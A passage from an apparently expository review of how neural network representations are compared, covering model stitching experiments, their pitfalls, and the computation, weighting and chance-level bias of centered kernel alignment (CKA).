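Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether real networks can be stitched in this way. They count two representations as similar only if both capture the same information about the input. A network that recognizes birds by shape and one that recognizes them by plumage are different by this standard, even if their outputs always match.

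They mainly used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with colored backgrounds added. They trained 18-layer residual networks on several versions of this dataset, then stitched them with a 1×1 convolution. They trained and tested the stitching layers on images in which each digit always had its own background color. The table gives accuracies on those images for networks cut before the first residual block.

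| What the model learned from | Alone | Its early layers in the digit model | The digit model's early layers in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with matching colors | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digits on random colors (the digit model) | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colors behind random digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colors with no digits | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

At all five cuts tested, every sender raised the digit model's accuracy above its original 97.8%, including a sender never trained on digits. The digit model and the color-patch model each improved the other, so a sender can improve a receiver without having the better representation. The stitching layer also does more than translate between representations, since even the digit model stitched to itself gained 1.7 points.

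These tests are the closest to ordinary practice because the digit model is still used to classify digits. But they don't rule out shared information, since the images contain digits as well as colors, and a network trained on colors may let some shape information through, especially at an early cut. Untrained senders also beat the digit model's baseline in this setup.

To rule out any use of digit shape, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the stitched network's input. They took a receiver trained on gray digits, with 99.0% accuracy, and a sender trained on plain color patches. They then trained and tested the stitching layer on color patches, with each color labeled as one digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every cut.

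They then replaced the sender with artificial activations. For each class, they drew one random vector of the size the stitching layer required and made thousands of examples by adding a little noise to it. These activations were fully compatible with the digit model. The next table shows the results for noise and for several real senders with larger receivers, all 50-layer residual networks.

| Cut before | Noise into ImageNet model | ImageNet model into birdsong model | ImageNet model into Stylized model | Stylized model into ImageNet model |
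|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% | 58.4% | 10.6% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 17.6% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% | 65.3% | 30.3% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Final linear layer | 100% | 88.4% | 74.3% | 49.2% |
| Baseline to match | 76.1% | 78.0% | 60.2% | 76.1% |

From the third block on, an ImageNet classifier sorted 1,000 clusters of random noise more accurately than it sorts photographs, because the clusters were easier to tell apart. Smith and colleagues think that clustering largely explains why their stitches worked. They tested this with a digit classifier by widening the noise clusters in stages. The hybrid's accuracy fell, as they predicted, but only from 99.7% to 96.0%, compared with 98% for the classifier alone.

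Another experiment comes close to demonstrating the matrix $S'$ directly. Smith and colleagues cut one digit classifier in two, stitched it back together and trained the stitching layer with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at later cuts but lost some accuracy at early ones. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer could convert the representation of a 7 into one that the receiver classified as an 8.

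The 88.4% result in the birdsong experiment shows that the ImageNet model separates ten kinds of photograph, but it is not evidence about birdsong. The receiver had learned to identify ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and the sender supplied photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The hybrid beat the receiver's baseline only at the last cut, where all that remains of the birdsong model is a linear classifier. A linear stitch followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the hybrid at that cut is equivalent to the ImageNet model with a linear classifier on top.

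Some stitches failed. The Stylized model had been trained on images repainted so that texture no longer indicated the class, which pushes a network toward using shape. It worked as a receiver from the third block on, but never as a sender. Smith and colleagues attribute this to its weak performance, since it classified only 56% of its own stylized images correctly. They also point out that whether a stitch counts as successful depends on the baseline. They required the hybrid to match the ImageNet model's 76.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The intact ImageNet model scored only 7.2% on the stylized images that the hybrid had to classify, and by that standard the stitch succeeded at every cut.

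### How far changed tasks bear on ordinary stitching

In the tests with color patches, noise, shifted labels and birdsong, the stitching layer learned a task that the receiver had never been trained on, but an ordinary stitch keeps the receiver's task and inputs. A network that can distinguish only colors could not pass an ordinary test on gray digits, because it cannot tell them apart.

The usual control with an untrained sender would also have shown that the color-patch result didn't depend on the sender's training. When Smith and colleagues passed color patches through an untrained network, the hybrid still reached 100% at every cut. Colors are so easy to tell apart that a linear classifier on an untrained network's activations identified them perfectly at every depth, while its accuracy on gray digits fell from 98% at the first block to 83% at the last layer. They respond that this strengthens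 their case, because the stitching layer and the receiver together act as "a complex but fixed probe" for clusters of any origin.

Both points seem right. A successful ordinary stitch supports the conclusion that the sender separates the test inputs into the receiver's classes in a form the stitching layer can use, but it doesn't show that both networks use the same features to do so. This weakens the evidence from deep cuts, where untrained senders fail. A trained sender that succeeds there must have learned something, but perhaps only to sort inputs by class. Two accurate classifiers trained on the same labels will do this near the output, so a good stitch between them is almost guaranteed.

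Successful stitching is stronger evidence of shared information when the sender was never trained on the receiver's labels, as with Bansal and colleagues' self-supervised networks. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case, in which the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet were fed into one trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The hybrids kept between 97.0% and 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy, but these figures greatly overstate how much information the networks share, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute would already keep 87.6%. At the deepest cut, where the hybrid kept 97.0%, the ImageNet layers preserved about three quarters of the receiver's accuracy above that baseline, which is still real evidence of common information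 about faces.

### Late layers that fit early ones

Even when the task stays the same, a stitch can succeed between layers that perform different functions. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They expected each layer to stitch well only to its counterpart and perhaps a neighbor or two, so good stitches would form a diagonal line in a grid with sender layers down the side and receiver layers along the top.

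Stitching a sender layer to a receiver layer gave accuracies around 90% for nearly every pair in which the receiver layer was at the same relative depth or earlier. On a grid of sender and receiver layers, these pairs form a triangle. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, which lie along the triangle's edge, so their results are consistent with this pattern. Untrained networks gave low accuracy almost everywhere, so an overly powerful stitching layer cannot be the whole explanation.

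Hernandez and colleagues consider two possible explanations. The first is that late layers still contain everything a receiver needs, either because networks discard less detail than people assume or because only the class matters. The second, which they call the "hacking" hypothesis, is that the stitching layer produces activations unlike any the receiver normally gets, but which still produce the right answer. To check for hacking, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, and did the same for stitching layers trained to imitate those activations. The layers trained on the task usually produced activations further from the receiver's, but the difference was smaller than they had expected under the hypothesis, and they left the question open.

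Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much better evidence for hacking. They trained ten small residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they trained a detector network to recognize whether activations were typical of that layer, using activations from unrelated images as counterexamples. Stitching layers trained on the task loss mostly produced activations that the detector could distinguish from genuine ones, often without error. In one residual network, stitching the output of the last of eight blocks in place of the first block's output kept essentially all of the accuracy, yet the detector identified the stitched activations perfectly.

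They also tested whether a similarity measure, given one layer of a network, identifies that same layer as the most similar one in the network. Any similarity measure should pass this test. A second test checked whether the measure finds the corresponding layer in a network that differs only in its random initialization.

| Measure | Same layer, residual network | Same layer, transformer | Counterpart, residual network | Counterpart, transformer |
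|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy of hybrid | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by closeness of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Part of this is probably a ceiling effect. When several layers all keep about 100% of the accuracy, small accidents of training decide which scores highest. But Balogh and Jelasity started each stitching layer from the direct-matching solution, which passes the same-layer test every time, so training on the task loss must have caused the failures. They caution that their evidence comes only from small image classifiers.

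The class-mean argument explains the triangle. Late sender layers have already separated the classes, so the stitching layer can give the receiver whatever activations will produce the right answers. Early sender layers have not separated them, and the few layers left in a receiver cut near its output cannot finish the job. High accuracy below the diagonal therefore shows only that the sender has separated the classes more than the receiver needs. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the general point that a stitch can succeed by producing only a small set of sufficient activations for each behavior, so its success does not show that the two networks perform the task in the same way.

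Two networks can usually be joined by more than one stitching layer. Csiszárik and colleagues trained several stitching layers between the same two networks, from different random starting weights, and averaged pairs of those that worked. The averages also worked on most of the networks' layers but often failed on the first three, which suggests that training had found quite separate solutions there.

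### Direct matching

Direct matching, which imitates the receiver's own activations, looks like the natural remedy because it does not reward unusual ones. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, whenever direct matching gave high similarity, the detector classified the stitched activations as typical of the receiver. The accuracy of networks stitched this way also did well on Ding and colleagues' specificity and sensitivity tests, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98.

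But direct matching can miss agreement. Csiszárik and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between the two methods, joined networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On a 20-layer residual network, task-loss matching was nearly perfect, while direct matching did very poorly at several layers. Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem. Their layers trained to imitate never reached high accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data, compared with four for the layers trained on the task.

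A least-squares fit weights all variation equally, but the receiver may depend on only a little of it. Suppose the receiver has one unit with a variance of 100 that its later layers don't use, and another with a variance of 1 that determines the predicted class. A stitching layer that reproduced the first perfectly and missed the second entirely would explain 99% of the variance, but the stitched network would classify at chance. The effect is milder in real networks. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions, choosing them by the task loss gave clearly better accuracy than choosing them by least squares.

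*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) raises the same objection and, as a compromise, trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations at every layer from the cut to the one before the output. Errors that the later layers amplify therefore add much more to the training loss than errors those layers ignore. The method needs no labels and resembles the final-feature matching that worked well for Mai and colleagues.

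None of these methods would reliably expose the color-for-digit substitution, though. In the three-class example, the receiver's activations for different handwritten 0s might scatter around (4, 0). The color sender gives all the 0s nearly the same activation because they are all on red. The best least-squares stitch therefore maps them all to the average of the receiver's activations, (4, 0), and the receiver classifies them as 0. The hybrid is accurate, and its activations are in the normal range. The fitting error does reflect the missing variation among 0s, but this error is small if the receiver's own clusters are tight.

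Keeping the stitching layer simple doesn't help either. Smith and colleagues penalized the size of its weights when they stitched a color sender to a digit receiver. With a weak penalty, accuracy stayed above 99.8% at every cut. A penalty strong enough to make this stitch fail also made a stitch from the color network to itself fail.

### Stitching in both directions

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) explains what a stitching penalty measures in terms of usable information. Ordinary information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another to an ideal observer, while usable information measures how much it reveals to a predictor from a restricted family, such as all linear classifiers. A layer may determine the label completely and still have little usable information about it, if the relation is too complicated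 for any predictor in the family to capture.

If the family consists of the receiver's late layers, with or without an allowed stitching layer in front, then the stitching penalty equals the usable information about the label that the receiver's representation provides and the sender's does not. The penalty here is measured in cross-entropy loss, with negative values set to zero. If the receiver's loss is 0.30 and the best hybrid's is 0.50, the sender's representation lacks 0.20 units of usable information that the receiver's has. This result depends heavily on the choice of family, because the family already contains the receiver's late layers, but it shows that the penalty concerns only information about the label.

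The penalty also measures stitching in only one direction. A network's own layer perfectly stitches the activations entering it to those leaving it, even if it discards information, but a stitch in the reverse direction may be impossible. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define similarity by the worse of the two directions. They trained stitches both ways for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The most common difference between directions was near zero, but many pairs were strongly asymmetric. They stitched convolutional networks only to each other, and fully connected networks only to each other, so these results too don't test differences between kinds of architecture.

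Requiring stitching to work in both directions rules out most of the high scores between mismatched layers. In Balogh and Jelasity's residual network, substituting the last block's output for the first's kept about 100% of the accuracy, but the reverse kept 40%, so the pair would score 40%, the lower of the two. The requirement does not rule out the substitution of color for digit information, because the digit model and the color-patch model each improved the other at the earliest cut.

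The color problem persists because, when color and digit always match, a network that detects either one has the same information about the label. The two representations are therefore equivalent for that task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that equivalence for a detailed task implies equivalence for any coarser task derived from it, but not the reverse. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. Using the same networks for both tasks, they found higher similarity for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions at the top of the scale. If the task is to reconstruct the input itself, only representations with all the same information pass. A more detailed task is the only one of these remedies that addresses the color problem directly. For example, the hybrid could not report how thick the digit's strokes are if the sender encodes only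 color. It would also fail on images whose colors and digits don't match, and testing it on them is a step toward the causal tests discussed later.

When stitching works better in one direction than the other, the difference may reflect how good each network is rather than how its information is organized. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports stitches between world models, networks that predict how an environment will change and that a planner can use to choose actions. Pairs of strong planners tended to work about equally well in both directions. Where one direction was much worse, the paper attributes the gap mainly to one model having been a weaker planner before stitching.

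### Why a failed stitch is also ambiguous

Balogh and Jelasity say that task-loss matching is still suitable for showing that networks are *not* functionally similar. The reasoning is that, because the method is so prone to false agreement, a failed stitch is evidence of a difference. But this holds only if the search for a stitching layer was thorough.

Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers from 50 random starting points and 50 times from the least-squares solution to see how much the starting point matters. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some random starts got stuck, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. Smith and colleagues, using an older type of convolutional network, found that a single stitch's accuracy varied between 40% and 80% depending on its random starting weights.

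Starting from a least-squares match does not guarantee that training on the task loss will improve accuracy. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2, least-squares matching followed by a linear classifier reached 49.4% accuracy on the satellite images. Further training on the task loss from that starting point lowered accuracy to 33.1%.

Even a perfect search would leave other explanations for a failed stitch. The two networks might hold the same information in forms that no linear map connects, like the gap and its square in the toy example. The sender might also be bad at the task, as the Stylized model was. A failure is evidence of a difference only if it persists across starting points and training objectives, the sender performs well on the test inputs, and the same procedure can stitch the receiver to itself.

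## How centered kernel alignment is computed

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a formula for comparing two networks' activation matrices. It requires no training, whereas a bad stitching result may only mean that the stitching layer was trained badly. The first step is to compute, within each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The second is to measure how closely the two sets of similarities agree. For example, they agree more when both networks represent a cat much like a dog and unlike a truck. Kornblith and colleagues note that neuroscientists had already used this idea to compare brain areas, individuals and species.

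### The four steps

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' activation matrices, with the same $n$ inputs in the same order.

1. Form each network's Gram matrix, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$.
2. Center both matrices by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean. Call the results $K'$ and $L'$.
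3. Take their inner product: multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add everything up.
4. Divide by the norm of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K', L' \rangle}{\|K'\| \, \|L'\|}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as a long vector. It is 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it can't fall below 0 for matrices of this kind.

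Take the earlier layer that places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and compare it with the version that stretches the first axis by 3. The centered Gram matrices are

$$K' = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -7 \\ 2 & 8 & -10 \\ -7 & -10 & 17 \end{pmatrix} \qquad L' = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 13 & -14 & 1 \\ -14 & 40 & -26 \\ 1 & -26 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their inner product is 15.56 and their norms are 2.91 and 7.15, so the score is about 0.75.

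Without centering, a large activation common to all inputs would dominate the comparison. If some unit in each network were near 100 for every input, every entry of both Gram matrices would be near 10,000 and the cosine would be close to 1 whatever the other units did. Centering the Gram matrix is equivalent to subtracting the average representation from every row, which centers the points on the origin without changing the distances between them. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, also proves that centering the matrix of squared distances between inputs, multiplied by −1/2, gives the same result. So this form of CKA can be computed from only the distances between inputs in each network.

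### HSIC and the form with covariances

Apart from a constant, steps 2 and 3 compute the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\text{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and multiplying by $H$ does the centering. CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

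Statisticians devised HSIC to test whether two sets of variables are independent. An HSIC of zero implies full independence under some measures of similarity between inputs, but under the plain inner product it implies only that no unit in one network is linearly correlated with any unit in the other. HSIC also depends on scale, so doubling all of one network's activations quadruples it, an effect that the division in CKA removes.

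For the plain inner product, there is an equivalent formula that never mentions Gram matrices. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ each have a mean of zero,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\| \, \|Y^\top Y\|}$$

Each entry of $X^\top Y$ corresponds to a pair of units, one from each network, and dividing the entry by $n - 1$ gives their covariance. The numerator is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs. In the three-input example, the four entries are 2, −2/3, −2 and 8/3, and their squares again add up to 15.56.

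With either formula, the two layers can differ in width. For 1,000 images, a layer of 512 units and a layer of 768 units each give a 1,000 by 1,000 Gram matrix. In the covariance form, the table is 512 by 768. The sum runs over every pair of units, so there is no need to match units between the layers. There is also no map to fit, although using too few inputs still raises the score for unrelated networks.

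Over the four inputs in the earlier table, toy networks A and B from the first section get a CKA of 0.68, although a linear map converts A's hidden layer into B's without error. The score is below 1 because B's first unit is ten times as large as its counterpart in A, not because the networks have different numbers of units. If B's first unit were equal to A's second, and its other two units were each A's first divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the score would be exactly 1. The squaring network, which has lost the information about which number was larger, gets 0.56 with A, so a harmless change of scale lowers the score nearly as much as a loss of information.

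### Scores after the three lossless changes

Accidental correlations affect CKA when there are only a few inputs, so we calculate the value it approaches as the number of inputs grows. We assume that the original units are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1.

A rotation preserves every distance, so CKA stays at 1.

For the stretch, the layer has two units and the first grows by a factor of 3. The covariances between original and stretched units are 3 and 1, and their squares add up to 10. The original layer's own covariance matrix has a norm of $\sqrt{1 + 1}$, and the stretched layer's has a norm of $\sqrt{81 + 1}$, because its variances are 9 and 1. The score is

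$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.78$$

For the noise, start from a layer of 512 units and add 1,000 columns of independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The noise has no covariance with the original units, so the numerator is 512, but it does enlarge the norm of the padded layer:

$$\frac{512}{\sqrt{512}\,\sqrt{1512}} = \sqrt{\frac{512}{1512}} \approx 0.58$$

For a layer of only two units, the same 1,000 columns would bring the score down to 0.04.

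The next table compares CKA with two older measures. Linear regression predicts one layer's activations from the other's and reports the share of variance explained. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which activations correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Its score in the table is the average squared correlation across these pairs.

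| Change | CKA | CCA | Regression, changed layer to original | Regression, original to changed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch by 3 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 noise columns | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, ran into the noise problem when they wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalizing similarity to it. They realized that CKA would be a poor penalty, because a network could copy the reference solution in a few dimensions, fill the rest with irrelevant activity, and bring the score arbitrarily close to zero. In their calculation, if the shared solution occupies $k$ dimensions and strong noise fills a very large number of others, CKA on $P$ inputs falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, or 0.03 for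 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs. They instead penalized how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the reference network's, because that prediction stays perfect however much noise the new network adds.

### Weighting by variance

All of these values follow from one fact, which is clearest when each representation is split into its principal components. These are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Write $\lambda_X^i$ for the variance along component $i$ of the first network, up to a constant, and $u_X^i$ for the list of values that the inputs take along it, scaled to length 1. Then

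$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each term is the squared correlation between a component of one network and a component of the other, weighted by the variances of both. CCA uses the same squared correlations without weights. Linear regression weights them only by the variance of the component in the layer being predicted.

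This weighting strongly favors high-variance components. Suppose each network has one component with a variance of 100 and a hundred components with a variance of 1, so the large component holds half of the total variance. If the networks share only the large component, CKA is 0.99 and CCA is 0.01. If they share only the hundred small ones, CKA is 0.01 and CCA is 0.99. Two networks can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 even if they have nothing in common in half of their variance.

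Kornblith and colleagues want this weighting. They add to the first section's two objections to ignoring every invertible linear map by arguing that distances between activations are meaningful in practice. Style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another, relies on them. They argue for ignoring rotations because, when the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as is common, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change how training is likely to go, while stretching them does. That argument is about typical training and doesn't cover every representation. Klabunde and colleagues point to word embeddings built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", for which equivalence up to rotation makes no sense.

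Weighting by variance is plausibly right for predicting what a network will learn next, but it is a doubtful guide to whether two networks share an abstraction, because a later layer can rely on a feature that accounts for very little variance.

### Linear and RBF kernels

The "kernel" in the name is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. The inner product is the linear kernel, and CKA without further qualification usually means linear CKA. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

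$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical representations and falls toward 0 with distance. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls, and researchers usually choose it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling a whole representation makes no difference. With a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median, two inputs at half the median distance have a similarity of 0.46, and two at the median distance have 0.04. Anything further away hardly counts, so the score is mostly about which inputs are close to each other.

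As the bandwidth grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. For small $u$, $\exp(-u)$ is close to $1 - u$. Centering removes the 1 and leaves the squared distances, which give linear CKA, as noted above. Alvarez bounds the gap between the two versions by a constant times $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth in units of the median distance and $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest distance between two inputs to the median distance. A few extreme outliers make $\rho$ large, so the two versions may need a larger bandwidth to agree closely. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both kernels in most of their experiments and mainly used the linear one. CKA is sensitive to stretches with either kernel.

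### Finding the corresponding layer

There is no ground truth for how similar two networks are, so Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If the same architecture is trained several times from different random weights, each layer in one copy should score as most similar to the layer at the same position in another copy.

The test used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and ten copies of a 12-sublayer Transformer encoder trained on English-to-German translation. For the Transformer, the test was repeated at four points within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest results. The table also includes two variants of CCA. SVCCA first drops the components with the least variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of one network's activations.

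| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported |
| SVCCA | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |

Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the convolutional network, which was tested without its output layer, and 8% for the Transformer. The results in the first column did much to make CKA the standard measure. The second column is mentioned less often, and in it CCA does about as well as linear CKA, and clearly better at some points.

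Layer size probably explains much of the contrast. In the convolutional network, an early layer produces about 16,000 activations per image and the last hidden layer produces 64. Two very wide layers can get a high CCA score whatever they represent, so CCA tends to favor wide layers over the corresponding ones. The Transformer's sublayers all have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens. HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, did poorly for a similar reason, because layers with large activations get high scores with every layer.

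CKA's advantage depends on the type of network. In Balogh and Jelasity's later version of the test, CKA nearly always found the corresponding layer in residual networks but usually missed it in small vision transformers. The test also considers only the order of the scores, so a measure could pass it by giving 0.4 to the right layer and 0.3 to all the others.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to show that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different late ones. Wider networks were more alike than narrow ones, as earlier work had also found. In networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper network seemed to fit in between those of the shallower one. In a network made eight times deeper than the original, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last layer, which suggested that they contributed little. Linear classifiers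 trained on each layer supported this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

In a 64-unit layer just before the output, two networks agreed along only about 10 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has 10 classes. A high score at that depth may reflect little more than both networks separating the classes, a problem that also affects stitches near the output.

### Wide and deep networks

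Storing every activation for a whole dataset takes a lot of memory. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) avoided this by averaging HSIC over batches of 256 images, using an estimator whose expected value doesn't depend on the batch size. They could then compare every pair of layers in residual networks of many widths and depths, and plot the scores as a heatmap.

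In small networks, layers became gradually less similar the further apart they were. In wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. This pattern, called the block structure, appeared as a bright square on the similarity map. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it depended on the network's size relative to the amount of training data. Removing some of the layers in the block hardly affected accuracy.

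When neither of two networks had a block, their layers at the same relative depth were similar, even if one network was wide and shallow and the other narrow and deep. This seems to support the Anna Karenina picture across architectures, though only within one family of designs. But the layers in a block did not resemble any layers in other networks, including copies that differed only in their random starting weights, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the block structure was unique to each model.

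The variance weighting explains much of this. Inside a block, a single principal component accounts for most of the variance, so CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two networks' first components. In a follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced that component to a small number of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in a copy trained from different random weights. When the researchers left out the 10% of images that contributed most, the block disappeared in all three networks they checked, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

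The low scores between blocks were therefore accurate, since the networks did differ in which images activated them most strongly. But the scores were poor evidence about how the networks represented everything else. Someone who used them to judge whether the networks shared concepts would have concluded that each large network learns its own, based on a background color.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

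Stitching studies had mostly joined networks of the same kind. CKA made it easy to compare different kinds. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare vision transformers with residual networks, mostly trained on 300 million images. The residual networks' CKA maps showed distinct stages, with early and late layers quite different, while the transformers were much more uniform from bottom to top.

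In a direct comparison, the lower half of a residual network's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer's layers was less similar to anything in the residual network, probably because those transformer layers mainly work on a special token used for the final classification.

The usual interpretation is that both designs pass through comparable stages and that the transformer gets through the early ones in fewer layers. The order of the matches supports this, because nothing built into the two networks would make their layers line up from bottom to top. It is weaker evidence that matched layers hold the same features. Raghu and colleagues caution that CKA reduces a comparison to a single number, so they added other experiments.

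A convolution in an early layer can combine only neighboring parts of an image, while a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions, can draw on any part of it from the start. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads in a transformer's first block by their average reach and compared each group with the early layers of a convolutional residual network. Similarity was highest for the heads with the shortest reach and fell steadily as reach increased. The transformer's first block therefore computed some features much like those of a convolutional network, along with others that a convolutional network's early layers cannot compute.

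## How centered kernel alignment misleads and how it is corrected

Several things besides shared features can raise or lower a CKA score: too few inputs, a search over many layers, a handful of extreme activations, and the choice of inputs and units. Statisticians can correct for the first two almost completely. The other two are harder to correct for, because a score can be accurate and still be weak evidence of what the networks have in common.

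### The score of two unrelated layers

Two unrelated layers should get a CKA score of 0, but with a limited number of inputs they score above 0. Suppose the $n \times d$ matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers with $d$ units each on $n$ inputs, and every activation is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. In its covariance form, CKA is $\|X^\top Y\|^2 / (\|X^\top X\| \, \|Y^\top Y\|)$.

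Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products of independent numbers. It averages 0, but its square averages $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the numerator is about $nd^2$.

In $X^\top X$, each of the $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n$ squares and comes to about $n$, so together their squares add up to about $dn^2$. The remaining entries, roughly $d^2$ of them, behave like those in the numerator and add about $nd^2$. The total is $nd(n+d)$, and the same holds for $Y^\top Y$. Therefore

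$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, two layers of pure noise score 0.8. Bringing that down to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. If the layers have different widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$, the chance level is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{n+d_X}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{n+d_Y}}$$

which gives 0.38 for layers of 512 and 768 units and 1,000 images.

This score comes mostly from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, and with 4,096 units it is close to 4,096. An entry for two different inputs is typically about 64 in magnitude, with a random sign. Every input resembles itself in both networks, so the two diagonals agree whatever the networks compute. In this example, the diagonal accounts for four fifths of each matrix's squared norm, which gives the score of 0.8.

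Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns. According to the formula, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, and it approaches 1 only if both layers are much wider than the number of inputs.

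Units in a real layer are correlated, which lowers the chance level. The same calculation works if the participation ratio replaces the width. For variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components, this ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

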